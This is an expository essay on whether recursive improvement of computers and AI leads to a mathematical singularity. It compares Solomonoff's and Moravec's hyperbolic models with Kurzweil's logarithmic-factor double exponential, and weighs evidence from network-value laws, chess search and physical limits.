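# Fast AI growth without a singularity: the equations and trend evidence of Moravec and Kurzweil

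## Growth curves and the meanings of "singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical stage of history at which machines improve machines so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. The idea starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use computers to design better computers, which then speed up the next design. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity can be a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. This raises the question of whether the feedback would make progress infinite at some date or only very fast.

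Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its present name. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his first on the subject, and his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) made the idea widely known. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had estimated when computer hardware would match the human brain, and Vinge cited him. Moravec later wrote a set of equations for Vinge's idea, in which progress becomes infinite at a finite date. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on optical character recognition and later on AI at Google, did most to popularise the word, through his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). But he argued for a logarithmic factor in the growth rate, which keeps progress finite at every date.

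The research organisation Forethought found in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which in its model is enough to make progress accelerate. This does not settle whether progress reaches infinity, because not all accelerating curves do.

### Moore's law and the growth equation

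Moore's law is the usual starting point. Kurzweil (2001) reports in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that Gordon Moore, then chairman of the chip maker Intel, noted in the mid-1970s that manufacturers could fit twice as many transistors on an integrated circuit every 24 months. Kurzweil adds that smaller circuits also run about twice as fast, because electrons travel a shorter distance, so computing power quadruples in the same period. Strictly, though, the law concerns only the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil prefers to track price-performance, the computation per second that a fixed sum of inflation-adjusted money buys, because it also captures improvements in how engineers arrange and use the transistors.

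A growth equation describes such trends in general terms:

dx/dt = f(x)

Here x is whatever is growing, such as transistors per chip, price-performance, or the stock of technical knowledge. The left side is the speed at which x grows at a given moment, and the rule f on the right gives that speed from the present size of x. Time does not appear on the right, so growth depends only on how much there already is, which makes the equation a model of feedback.

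If f is constant, x grows by the same amount every year and there is no feedback. If f is proportional to x, so that dx/dt = kx, a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast, and growth is exponential. The doubling time is then constant at about 0.69/k, so a k of 0.35 per year gives the two-year doublings of Moore's law. If f rises faster than in proportion to x, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the doubling times shrink towards zero, rather than levelling off at a year or a month, the curve eventually overtakes every exponential, and growth is super-exponential.

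### Three sequences of doublings

A thought experiment shows how broad that last category is. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes their designers two years of work. Human designers work at a steady pace, so each doubling takes two calendar years and speed grows exponentially. Ten doublings take 20 years, and a hundred take 200.

Now suppose the designers are programs that run on the computers they design. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a version of this argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. Each doubling still takes the designers two years of subjective time. But after the first doubling they think twice as fast, so they finish the second in one calendar year, the third in six months, the fourth in three months, and so on. The total time in years, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., never exceeds 4, because each doubling takes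 half the time remaining before the end of year 4. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. The curve through these points is x = 4/(4 − t), with t in years and a starting size of 1. It is an example of hyperbolic growth, which follows 1/(T − t), or a power of it, and reaches infinity at the finite date T.

The infinity comes from assuming that designers speed up as much as the machines do. Suppose they speed up less, so that the first doubling again takes 2 years and the second 1 year, but the third takes 2/3 of a year, the fourth 1/2, and in general the nth takes 2/n years. These times also shrink towards zero, and ten doublings take about 5.9 years and a hundred about 10.4. But infinitely many doublings can't fit into a finite time. The third and fourth together take more than a year, as do the fifth to the eighth and the ninth to the sixteenth. Each further group, with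 twice as many doublings as the last, also takes more than a year, so the total time grows without limit.

| Doublings completed | Size (start = 1) | Years, if each takes 2 years | Years, if the nth takes 2/n | Years, if each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.67 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 5.86 | 3.996 |
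| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 200 | 10.4 | 4, less about 10⁻²² seconds |

The 2/n sequence produces double exponential growth. After the early steps, the number of completed doublings multiplies by ten about every 4.6 years, so a thousand doublings take about 15 years and a million take about 29. The size of x is 2 raised to that number, so the exponent grows exponentially. This growth is very fast but sub-singular, meaning that x has a finite value at every finite date.

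The word "logarithmic" often appears in descriptions of double exponential growth, and it is easy to misread. It refers to a factor in the growth rate. After ten doublings in the 2/n sequence, the machines are 1,024 times as fast, but the eleventh doubling takes 2/11 of a year, so design work is going only 11 times as fast as at the start. The number of doublings is the logarithm of the size (to base 2), and the designers' speed rises roughly with this logarithm, whereas in the hyperbolic case it rises with the size itself. Capability that grew as the logarithm of *time* would instead slow down. If it gained a certain amount between year 1 and year 10, it would need until year 100 to gain the same amount again, and until year 1,000 for the next.

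### How the curves look on a chart

Charts of technological growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which every doubling takes up the same height, whether from 1 to 2 or from a million to two million. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a chart. Double exponential growth curves upward, with the same shape that exponential growth has on a linear axis. A hyperbola also curves upward, but it approaches a vertical line at T without ever reaching it.

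A double exponential and a hyperbola are hard to tell apart early on. In the table, they coincide for the first two doublings, and the third takes eight months on the double exponential and six on the hyperbola. The tenth takes about 73 days on the former and less than a day and a half on the latter, but a forecaster who waited for that evidence would be almost at the date being forecast. When Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers, he found a line that curved upward, and he read it as exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth. Such a curve is evidence against a plain exponential, but it isn't enough to decide between a double exponential and a hyperbola.

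In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) held that a forecaster may extend a straight line only on a plot with a linear time axis and a logarithmic axis for the measured quantity. Even then, he added, the forecaster must check that the technologies needed to continue the trend exist and will not saturate.

### What writers mean by "singularity"

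The date T of a hyperbola is a finite-time singularity in the mathematical sense. Most people who write about the technological singularity mean something else. The earliest use they cite is a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, reported by Stanislaw Ulam in 1958, that accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought that von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress. He turned to the statistician I. J. Good for the idea of a runaway. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

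Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "singularity" from this literature. Some concern growth: accelerating change in general, technology that speeds up its own improvement, and Good's intelligence explosion. Others concern an event, such as the emergence of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation, or a crisis caused by growing complexity. Two more are Vinge's horizon of prediction and the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve. At that point growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most readers expect from the word. The ninth meaning is infinite progress in finite time. Sandberg says that few, if any, find this plausible, and names the physicist Frank Tipler as a possible exception, for his theory about the final state of a collapsing universe.

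Growth can lead to a singularity in one of these senses but not in another. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence improves by a fixed amount each year and eventually passes a constant human level. That would be a singularity for Vinge, who wrote that superhumanity was its essence, although the growth involves no infinity and is not even exponential. Conversely, a chip industry growing hyperbolically would be heading for a mathematical singularity even if its chips ran only ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

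Vinge defined the Singularity in terms of knowledge, as "a point where our models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected greater-than-human minds to create still greater ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Both the halving sequence and the 2/n sequence fit that description, and he gave no equation to distinguish them. Sandberg likewise notes that if new technology shortens the doubling time, the result may be a finite-time singularity or merely accelerating growth, depending on the exact form of the function.

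Kurzweil says explicitly that he does not mean a mathematical singularity. In 2001 he described "a rupture in the fabric of human history" but added that, mathematically, there is no discontinuity and growth rates stay finite. Five years later he compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see, and called discussions of infinity irrelevant. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, again calls the term a metaphor and says that rates of change will not become infinite. Kurzweil is also less pessimistic about the horizon than Vinge. He thinks people can already say meaningful things about what lies beyond it and will understand more as they merge with their machines.

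Exponential growth has no "nearly vertical phase", although Kurzweil's 2001 essay refers to one. Where the curve seems to turn vertical depends on the scale of the chart, and on a logarithmic axis it is a straight line. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil accepts that an exponential looks the same everywhere, and he places the break in the curve's consequences instead. When the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, a few thousand scientists noticed; when it later grew from 10 million to 80 million, by the same factor and at the same pace, it changed society. This defence is reasonable, but it does not give the singularity a date. Unlike a hyperbola, whose equation and starting values determine the date T, exponential and double exponential curves contain no special date, so Kurzweil's estimate of about 2045 has to rest on a judgement about how much computing power would transform human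 life.

Chalmers distinguishes fewer meanings of "singularity" than Sandberg does. His loose sense is rapid change with unpredictable consequences, and his very strict sense is speed and intelligence going to infinity. He places Good's intelligence explosion between these, whether or not it leads to infinity, and considers it the core of the idea. He accepts that known physics rules out the very strict sense, because no process can keep doubling forever in a universe with finite energy. But he thinks the subject still matters, because intelligence might go far beyond the human level before it reached any physical limit.

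Sandberg complains that critics have used the word "singularity" to dismiss the technological singularity as unphysical. He points out that theories of gravity also contain mathematical singularities, which physicists take as a sign of where the theory stops applying. On this reading, if a hyperbolic model fits the record so far and reaches infinity at a time T four years ahead, some factor outside the model should take over within four years. Physical limits would stop a double exponential too, but its equation gives no date by which this must happen, because its value is finite at all times.

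## Moravec's equations for feedback that ends in a singularity

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion had no equations, as *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of inductive inference, published a model with a singularity. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) credits him with the first paper on the subject. Moravec's equations date from 1999 and 2003.

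### Solomonoff's model of 1985

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered a time when a machine can solve scientific problems about as well as a human. Training the first such machine would be expensive, but copying its memory into a second would cost very little, so people could buy thousands of artificial computer scientists. These would help make computers cheaper, and the same money would then buy more artificial scientists.

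The model has two quantities. C is the effective size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, and x is price-performance. Both start at 1. With a prime for the rate of change per year, and log for the natural logarithm, the equations are

C' = Rx

(log x)' = AC

In the first equation, R is the yearly spending on AI. An R of 1 means a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubles computing power per dollar every four years, which makes A equal to (log 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would double it in two years.

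The two equations combine into one. Since x' = ACx and C' = Rx, a small increase in C comes with an increase in x that is AC/R times as large. Adding up these increases gives x = 1 + A(C² − 1)/(2R), and therefore

C' = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

For large C, the community grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, and for any positive R it becomes infinite in a finite time. Solomonoff gives that time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, and Sandberg repeats these figures. Integrating the equation directly gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so the published figures are each about a tenth of a year too high, which doesn't affect the argument.

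Cutting spending a hundredfold multiplies the time to the infinity by less than five. With a small budget, the machines contribute almost nothing until computing has become cheap, but human researchers are making it cheaper anyway. At low values of R, each tenfold cut adds about 13 years, which is how long computing takes to become ten times cheaper when its price halves every four years.

Solomonoff's forecast used the middle case. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars that year, but only about 100 million forty years later, when the model starts. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts what he called the "infinity point" 11 years later. Most of the growth happens near the end. According to the equation, the community doubles after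 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years, and reaches a hundred times that size about six weeks before the infinity point.

Moravec did not expect growth to become infinite, and forecast a growth factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. Like Sandberg, he took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. Past cost declines had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. But in an afterthought to the paper, he argued that a machine n times as large should do more than n times as much science, because its parts can share everything they know, whereas human scientists have to put their ideas into words.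 If so, the feedback is stronger than in his equations.

### Speed as the exponential of knowledge

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, left money out. His two quantities are world knowledge, W, meaning what people and machines know about building computers, and computing speed, V, which is how much computation that knowledge yields. He chose units that remove all constants and began with

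V = exp(W)

So each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor, and adding 0.69 units of knowledge doubles speed. The model also needs a rule for how fast knowledge grows, and Moravec tried three.

Suppose first that a constant number of humans do all the research, at a steady pace and without help from computers. Then dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law. If speed doubles every two years, one unit of time in the model is about 2.9 years.

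Now suppose that computers do all the research and produce knowledge in proportion to their speed. Then dW/dt = V, or exp(−W) dW = dt, so each further increment of knowledge takes exponentially less time. With the clock set to run from negative values up to zero, the solution is

W = log(−1/t) and V = −1/t

The second of these is a hyperbola. Speed and knowledge both become infinite at t = 0, but knowledge is still small one second earlier. If one unit of time is 2.9 years, V is then about 90 million while W is only about 18, which the unaided humans of the first case would accumulate in 53 years.

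Moravec considered a mixture most realistic, in which humans keep working at their steady pace while computers contribute more and more:

dW/dt = 1 + V, with the solution V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1)

Long before t = 0, the computers' share is negligible, so W grows linearly and V follows Moore's law. Around t = −1, W bends upward like an exponential, and at t = 0 it becomes infinite. The computers add knowledge as fast as all the human researchers when V = 1, which happens at t = −0.69, exactly one doubling time of the old Moore's law before the singularity. The table shows the approach to the singularity for a Moore's law doubling time of two years.

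| Time before the singularity | Computers' contribution to research (humans = 1) | Doubling time of speed at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.001 | 2 years |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 1.94 years |
| 4 years | 0.33 | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 1 | 1 year |
| 1 year | 2.4 | 7 months |
| 1 month | 34 | 3 weeks |
| 1 day | about 1,050 | 17 hours |

Ten years before the singularity, the doubling time is only about three weeks shorter than it has always been, so someone who watched only computer speed would have little reason to expect anything unusual.

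### Why innovations might multiply, and what happens if they do so less

The singularity in these solutions depends on V = exp(W). Moravec's reason for this equation was that the gains from independent innovations multiply. A better sorting algorithm might give the same result with half the computation. A simpler processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a new kind of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, these three innovations give eight times the computation, and n such innovations give 2ⁿ times. If knowledge is a count of innovations, speed is exponential in knowledge.

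He then called the assumption "surely too optimistic". A lot of new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. For instance, a second sorting algorithm replaces the first, so their gains do not multiply. Searching a growing stock of knowledge may also take more and more computation.

So Moravec weakened the assumption to see when the singularity would disappear. It still occurs with V = exp(√W), and even with V = exp(W^(1/4)), where knowledge has to grow sixteenfold to double the exponent, but it occurs later. If computers do all the research and W starts at zero, integrating gives a singularity after 1 unit of time for exp(W), 2 for exp(√W) and 24 for exp(W^(1/4)). He found plain exponential growth only with V = W, where speed is proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil's equations of 2001 start from that proportional relation.

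Between V = W and the exponentials lie the powers of W, which Moravec had expected to be tame. He tried the square, and had a reason for that too. If the power of each computer grows in proportion to knowledge, and the number of computers does as well, the world's total computing power grows as V = W². With humans still contributing their steady 1, the equation is

dW/dt = 1 + W², with the solution W = tan(t)

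The tangent becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57, and again at regular intervals afterwards. The later singularities have no historical meaning, because just after π/2 the formula gives a huge negative number for knowledge.

This is Solomonoff's model in different units. In his model, price-performance also rises with the square of the quantity that drives it, and the solution is also a tangent function whenever R is above about 0.087. In both models, the feedback comes from better machines and more of them. These two effects multiply to produce a singularity, which neither would produce if the other stayed constant.

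Under weaker assumptions such as V = W², a constant number of human researchers no longer produces Moore's law, a consequence Moravec did not discuss. Their knowledge grows as t, so speed grows as t² and each doubling takes longer than the last. To keep speed doubling every two years, human research effort would have to double every four. This is closer to what happened than the original assumption. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Moore's law has needed growing amounts of labour and capital, which counts against V = exp(W) with a steady workforce but is consistent with V = W².

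### Any exponent above one

The 1999 note left a gap. Proportional feedback gave an exponential and squared feedback a singularity, but Moravec could not solve the cases in between. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, merged the two quantities into a single x and wrote an exponent slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1

The solution is

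x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ

which becomes infinite at t = n. For n = 1 the exponent is 2 and the singularity comes at t = 1. For n = 100 the exponent is 1.01 and it comes at t = 100. As n grows, the exponent approaches 1, the singularity recedes, and the formula turns into eᵗ, of which (n/(n − t))ⁿ for infinite n is one of the standard definitions. Only in that limit does the singularity disappear.

A change of variable shows why every exponent above 1 produces a singularity. Let y = 1/x^(1/n). Differentiating and substituting the growth equation gives dy/dt = −1/n, which is constant. So y falls in a straight line from 1 and reaches zero at t = n, when x becomes infinite. The doubling times also show this. Each time x doubles, its percentage growth rate rises by a factor of 2^(1/n), so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. The total time for all the doublings is therefore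 finite, whether that fraction is a half, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, or 99 per cent.

The doubling time at the current rate also falls linearly, reaching zero at the singularity. In the next table, it is assumed to start at two years.

| Exponent | n | Years until the singularity | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Fall in doubling time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
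| 2 | 1 | 2.9 | 50% | 253 days |
| 1.5 | 2 | 5.8 | 71% | 127 days |
| 1.1 | 10 | 29 | 93% | 25 days |
| 1.01 | 100 | 289 | 99.3% | 2.5 days |
| 1 | infinite | never | 100% | none |

In the row for 1.01, detecting the singularity in advance would require noticing that a two-year doubling time was getting shorter by two and a half days a year. The curve reaches twice the height of a true exponential only after 33 years, when x has grown about 160,000-fold. In general, log x is t plus a correction of about t²/(2n), and as long as the correction is small, an exponential fits the data equally well.

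Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied a random version of this law that comes close to Moravec's picture of separate innovations. Improvements arrive one at a time, each multiplies capability by some factor, and the average wait for the next one shrinks as a power of the capability reached so far. They proved that capability is certain to become infinite in finite time if the exponent in the corresponding growth equation is above 1, and that it never does otherwise, so chance in the model affects only the date. With an exponent of 1.39 and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, the smooth equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months, which they offer as an illustration, not a forecast.

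Li and colleagues also derived a formula for how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from a constant rate. If each improvement doubles capability and the observer knows the starting rate, the formula gives about 19 doublings for an exponent of 1.1 and 88 for 1.01, at an error level of 5 per cent. By the nineteenth doubling, a process with an exponent of 1.1 is on average nearly three quarters of the way to its singularity. Real observers have a harder task because they do not see every improvement when it happens and must also estimate the starting rate.

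The 2003 result covers only powers of x. Moravec's note also considers growth rates with logarithmic factors, some of which produce faster growth than any exponential without a singularity. The conclusion for powers is firm, but it makes a singularity depend on whether the exponent is exactly 1 or slightly above it, which no measurement could settle.

### A change of regime

Moravec offered the equations as a model of Vinge's singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Neither of his notes predicts that anything real will become infinite or gives a calendar date. The equation dW/dt = 1 + V describes a change like the one Vinge meant. The number of human researchers sets the pace of research while V is well below 1, and the speed of machines sets it once V is well above 1. This shift happens at finite values. If some physical limit stopped V at 1,000, research would still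 have gone from human speed to a thousand times that, with most of the increase coming within two years.

Later writers interpret such models similarly. Ord finds it plausible that growth would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as machines took over the research, then continue as a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally level off. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), which calls the feedback "Solomonoff's law", allows that engineering difficulties may stop the process early enough to make it more of a phase transition than a singularity.

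World population used to follow a hyperbola but no longer does. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve proportional to 1/(T − t), Moravec's case of n = 1, to two thousand years of population figures. Their curve goes to infinity at T, which they calculated as Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Sandberg, the observed population has not fitted the curve since 1970. He cites one explanation that keeps the underlying law, in which growth is proportional to the square of the population, but removes the singularity by including a limit on how fast humans can reproduce.

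## Kurzweil's logarithmic term, which removes the singularity

Moravec found that any exponent above 1 in the growth equation produces a singularity. In correspondence with Moravec and Vinge in 1999 and 2003, part of which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil wrote that he could see no good theoretical reason for knowledge to grow at a rate equal to its size "raised to a power greater than 1". He thought he could justify a growth rate with one factor proportional to the size and another proportional to its logarithm. His appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), presents the equations and derives double exponential growth in two ways.

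### Resources that grow on their own

The appendix uses the same two quantities as Moravec, world knowledge W and computing speed V (here, speed per unit of cost), but makes speed proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W. Kurzweil calls this assumption conservative because he agrees with Moravec that independent innovations multiply each other's gains. If computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = c₂V, and the result is plain exponential growth. With Moravec's V = exp(W) instead, the same feedback would already end in a singularity.

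A plain exponential did not satisfy Kurzweil either, because in his data the doubling time of computing power had shrunk from three years to one over the twentieth century. He therefore added a third quantity, N, for the resources that society devotes to computing, and assumed that N grows exponentially on its own:

V = c₁W

N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now itself an exponential function of time. Starting from W₀, the solution is

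W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(exp(c₄t) − 1)]

which is a double exponential, finite at every date. (The book omits the −1, which only changes the constant in front.) Kurzweil had made the same assumptions in his 2001 essay but solved the equations wrongly. The expression he printed there has the form (b^(ct))^(dt). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this equals b^(cdt²), whose growth rate rises only in a straight line.

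Sandberg questions why N should grow independently of W, and Moravec raised the same objection. Better computers make an economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computers. Kurzweil himself writes in his appendix that the exponentially growing power of technology makes the economy grow exponentially. But if W and N both grow exponentially and W drives N, then N is proportional to a power of W. Suppose computing power doubles every year and spending on it doubles every five years. Spending then doubles each time W grows 32-fold, so N is proportional to W^(1/5) and dW/dt to W^1.2. By Moravec's result for powers, W becomes infinite after about seven years, or later if N is proportional to a smaller positive power of W.

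Sufficiently weak positive feedback from W to N does not restore the singularity, although Sandberg concludes that any positive feedback would. If N = 1 + ln W, for example, resources still rise with knowledge, but the equation becomes dW/dt = W(1 + ln W), which has a double exponential solution that stays finite at any finite time.

Kurzweil's independent N has the same logarithmic relation to W. With all the constants set to 1, N is eᵗ and W is exp(eᵗ − 1), so N equals 1 + ln W. When knowledge has grown a millionfold, resources have grown about 15-fold, and when knowledge has grown a trillionfold, about 29-fold. So the first route, in which N grows independently, leads to a double exponential only if spending on computing responds very weakly to what computers can do.

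### The logarithm as part of the growth equation

The second route has no separate quantity for resources:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

To solve it, let u = ln W. Then du/dt is dW/dt divided by W, which is 1 + u. If W starts at 1, u starts at 0, so 1 + u = eᵗ and

W = exp(eᵗ − 1)

Moravec gives the same equation and solution in his 2003 note, and calls the result "vastly fast" but free of a singularity. The book instead prints W = exp(eᵗ), which solves dW/dt = W ln W. This equation lacks the first term, and its curve starts at W = 2.72. The slip does not affect Kurzweil's conclusion, since both curves are double exponentials.

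The equation cannot describe the whole history of knowledge. The factor 1 + ln W is zero when W is 1/e, or about 37 per cent of its starting value, and negative below that, where knowledge would shrink. The solution levels off at 1/e, not zero, as it is traced back in time. This is awkward for Kurzweil, who applies his law of accelerating returns to all of evolution, but the equation could still hold from some recent date onwards. He had three reasons to think it does: the value of networks, the cost of search in problems like chess, and the finiteness of the world.

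### What a network is worth

The appendix explains the logarithmic term as a network effect. Kurzweil argues that if the Internet doubles in size, its value to him increases but does not double. He assumes the value to each user grows as log n, where n is the number of users, so the value of the whole network grows as n log n. In his growth equation, knowledge takes the place of n.

He was arguing against Metcalfe's law, which makes the value of a network proportional to n² because each of its n members can connect with n − 1 others, making n(n − 1) connections. Robert Metcalfe invented Ethernet, which links computers in a local network, and recalls that the law began in the early 1980s as a tool for selling it (Metcalfe, 2013). A growth rate of W² would bring the singularity back, so Kurzweil's case depends on which formula is right.

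Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) gave several quantitative arguments for n log n. *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong* (2006), which they wrote with Bob Briscoe, presented the case to a wider audience. The three objected that Metcalfe's reasoning treats all connections as equally valuable, although most people exchange many messages with a few contacts and hardly any with the rest. They assumed that the values of a member's connections follow Zipf's law, a pattern known from word counts, in which the item of rank k has 1/k times the weight of the first. The value of the network to one member is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(n − 1), which is close to log n plus a constant. This sum is about 7.5 for a network of a thousand people and 14.4 for a network of a million, so a thousandfold increase in size doesn't quite double the value to each member.

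The two formulas differ most clearly when networks merge. The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005), a news item on Kurzweil's own site, gives the example of two networks with 1,048,576 (2^20) members each. Merging them raises the base-2 logarithm of the membership from 20 to 21, so the merged network is worth 5 per cent more than the two separate networks combined. Under Metcalfe's law, it is worth 100 per cent more.

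The derivation from Zipf's law gives a logarithm only if the value of contacts falls off exactly as 1/k, and a small change in that exponent can bring back the singularity. If the value falls off as 1/k^0.9, the value to each member eventually grows as n^0.1 and the total value of the network as n^1.1, and a growth equation of that form has a singularity. If it falls off as 1/k^1.1, the value to each member never exceeds about 10.6 times that of the first contact, and growth ends up as a plain exponential. So n log n is the borderline case, and real correspondence is unlikely to follow Zipf's law that precisely.

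For about thirty years neither side tested its formula on the value of real networks. Van Hove (2014) showed that one of the arguments against Metcalfe's law was flawed, but left the choice between the laws to be settled by data. By then Metcalfe had fitted his law to ten years of Facebook's revenue, using monthly active users as n. Zhang and Xu (2023) reported in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law* that a still steeper curve seemed to fit later data better. They compared several formulas with the revenue of Facebook and of Tencent, which owns the Chinese messaging services QQ and WeChat. The table gives the typical error of each fit as a percentage of the range of revenue.

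| Value proportional to | Facebook, 2004–2020 | Tencent, 2003–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 14.8% | 16.9% |
| n log n | 14.3% | 16.4% |
| n² | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| n³ | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| n⁴ | 6.8% | 7.7% |

Between 2013 and 2020, Facebook's users increased 2.3-fold, from 1.23 to 2.80 billion, and its revenue increased almost 11-fold, from $7.87 to $85.97 billion. If revenue were proportional to n log n, where n is the number of users, it would have grown 2.4-fold. It would have grown 5.2-fold if proportional to n² and nearly 12-fold if proportional to n³.

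Other studies also favour the steeper formulas. *Network Effects in Facebook* found that value per user rose more between 2011 and 2017 than Metcalfe's law implies. Van Hove (2016) corrected several flaws in the method of an earlier comparison by Madureira and colleagues and found that n² fitted better than n log n, contrary to their result. The best evidence for n log n comes from smaller networks. Zhang and Xu found that it fitted LinkedIn best in the periods from 2010–2014 to 2013–2017, and the Chinese network Weibo in 2012–2016, but that Metcalfe's law fitted both better in later years.

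These results weaken Kurzweil's argument less than the table suggests. Revenue per user rises for reasons unrelated to the size of the network, such as better connections or new services. Between 2018 and 2019, Tencent's users fell slightly, from 1.91 to 1.89 billion, while its revenue rose from 45.5 to 54.1 billion dollars, and no formula in which value rises with n can account for that. Fitting revenue to users alone counts all such gains as part of the network effect.

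The bigger problem is that Kurzweil gives no reason why the growth of knowledge should follow the same formula as the value of a network. Metcalfe's law and its rivals describe what a network of a given size is worth to its users, or how much its owner can earn from them, whereas W ln W in the growth equation is the speed at which a body of knowledge produces more knowledge. Even perfect evidence for n log n in social networks would therefore be weak evidence about research.

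### Chess and the cost of search

Kurzweil's second reason, which has more to do with research, was that linear gains in knowledge need exponential gains in computing, as in chess. A chess program has to examine several times as many positions for each additional move it looks ahead.

To get from there to his equation, let k be the stock of knowledge and P the performance of computers. Suppose that innovations multiply, as in Moravec's original assumption, so that P = exp(k). Suppose also that machines think more deeply only in proportion to log P, and that the pace of discovery follows the depth of their thinking:

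dk/dt = log P

A small addition to k raises P by the same percentage, so dP/dt = P dk/dt, and therefore

dP/dt = P log P

Since log P is k, knowledge grows exponentially and performance double exponentially. The constants of proportionality affect the speed of growth but can't produce a singularity. Moravec's singular model differs only in that the rate of discovery is proportional to P itself. Kurzweil can therefore accept the multiplying innovations that Moravec thought too optimistic and still avoid an infinity. Ord later defended the same form.

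But chess may be a poor guide to research as a whole. A program choosing a move has one problem to solve, so extra computing can only help it search deeper, but a research community with a thousand times the computing can work on a thousand problems at once. Solomonoff's model relies on this by assuming that twice as many artificial scientists do twice the work. If most discoveries come from work that researchers can divide up, the pace is proportional to P and the singularity returns. Kurzweil's equation holds only if the pace depends on deep search in a few hard problems that come one after another.

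It also matters whether the logarithm applies to the pace of discovery or to the total discovered so far. Sandberg mentions Rescher's law, according to which the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows as the logarithm of everything ever invested in research. (Second-rate findings may grow in proportion to the investment.) If C is all the computing ever used for research, this means k = a log C, where a is a constant. Performance is then exp(k) = Cᵃ. Assuming that all computing goes into research, C grows at the rate P, so

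dC/dt = Cᵃ

which is the power law again. Growth is singular if a is above 1, exponential if a is exactly 1 and slower than exponential if a is below 1. The constant a is the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of total research. So each equal gain in knowledge can require a multiplication of effort, as Kurzweil says, and growth can still become infinite, provided that each gain improves the computers enough.

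### A finite world

Kurzweil's third reason is that he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite. According to Sandberg, this was Kurzweil's main reason in their correspondence for tentatively ruling out growth faster than a double exponential. Economists have used a similar principle to choose their equations. Sandberg quotes a pair of papers that came to require of any plausible model that knowledge not become infinite in finite time and that it approach zero in the infinitely distant past. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself, only the first power, which gives plain exponential growth, meets both conditions. Kurzweil's equation meets the first but not the second, because its solution approaches 1/e rather than zero going back in time.

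The physical argument rules out infinity, but it also rules out Kurzweil's own curve and every exponential. Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a region of given size and energy can hold. For one kilogram within a metre, the limit is around 10⁴³ bits. A quantity that starts at one bit with a doubling time of two years would reach it after 286 years on an exponential, about 13 years on the double exponential, and just under three years on the hyperbola. More space would not sustain such growth for long, because even if a civilisation expanded at the speed of light, the volume it filled would grow only as the cube of time.

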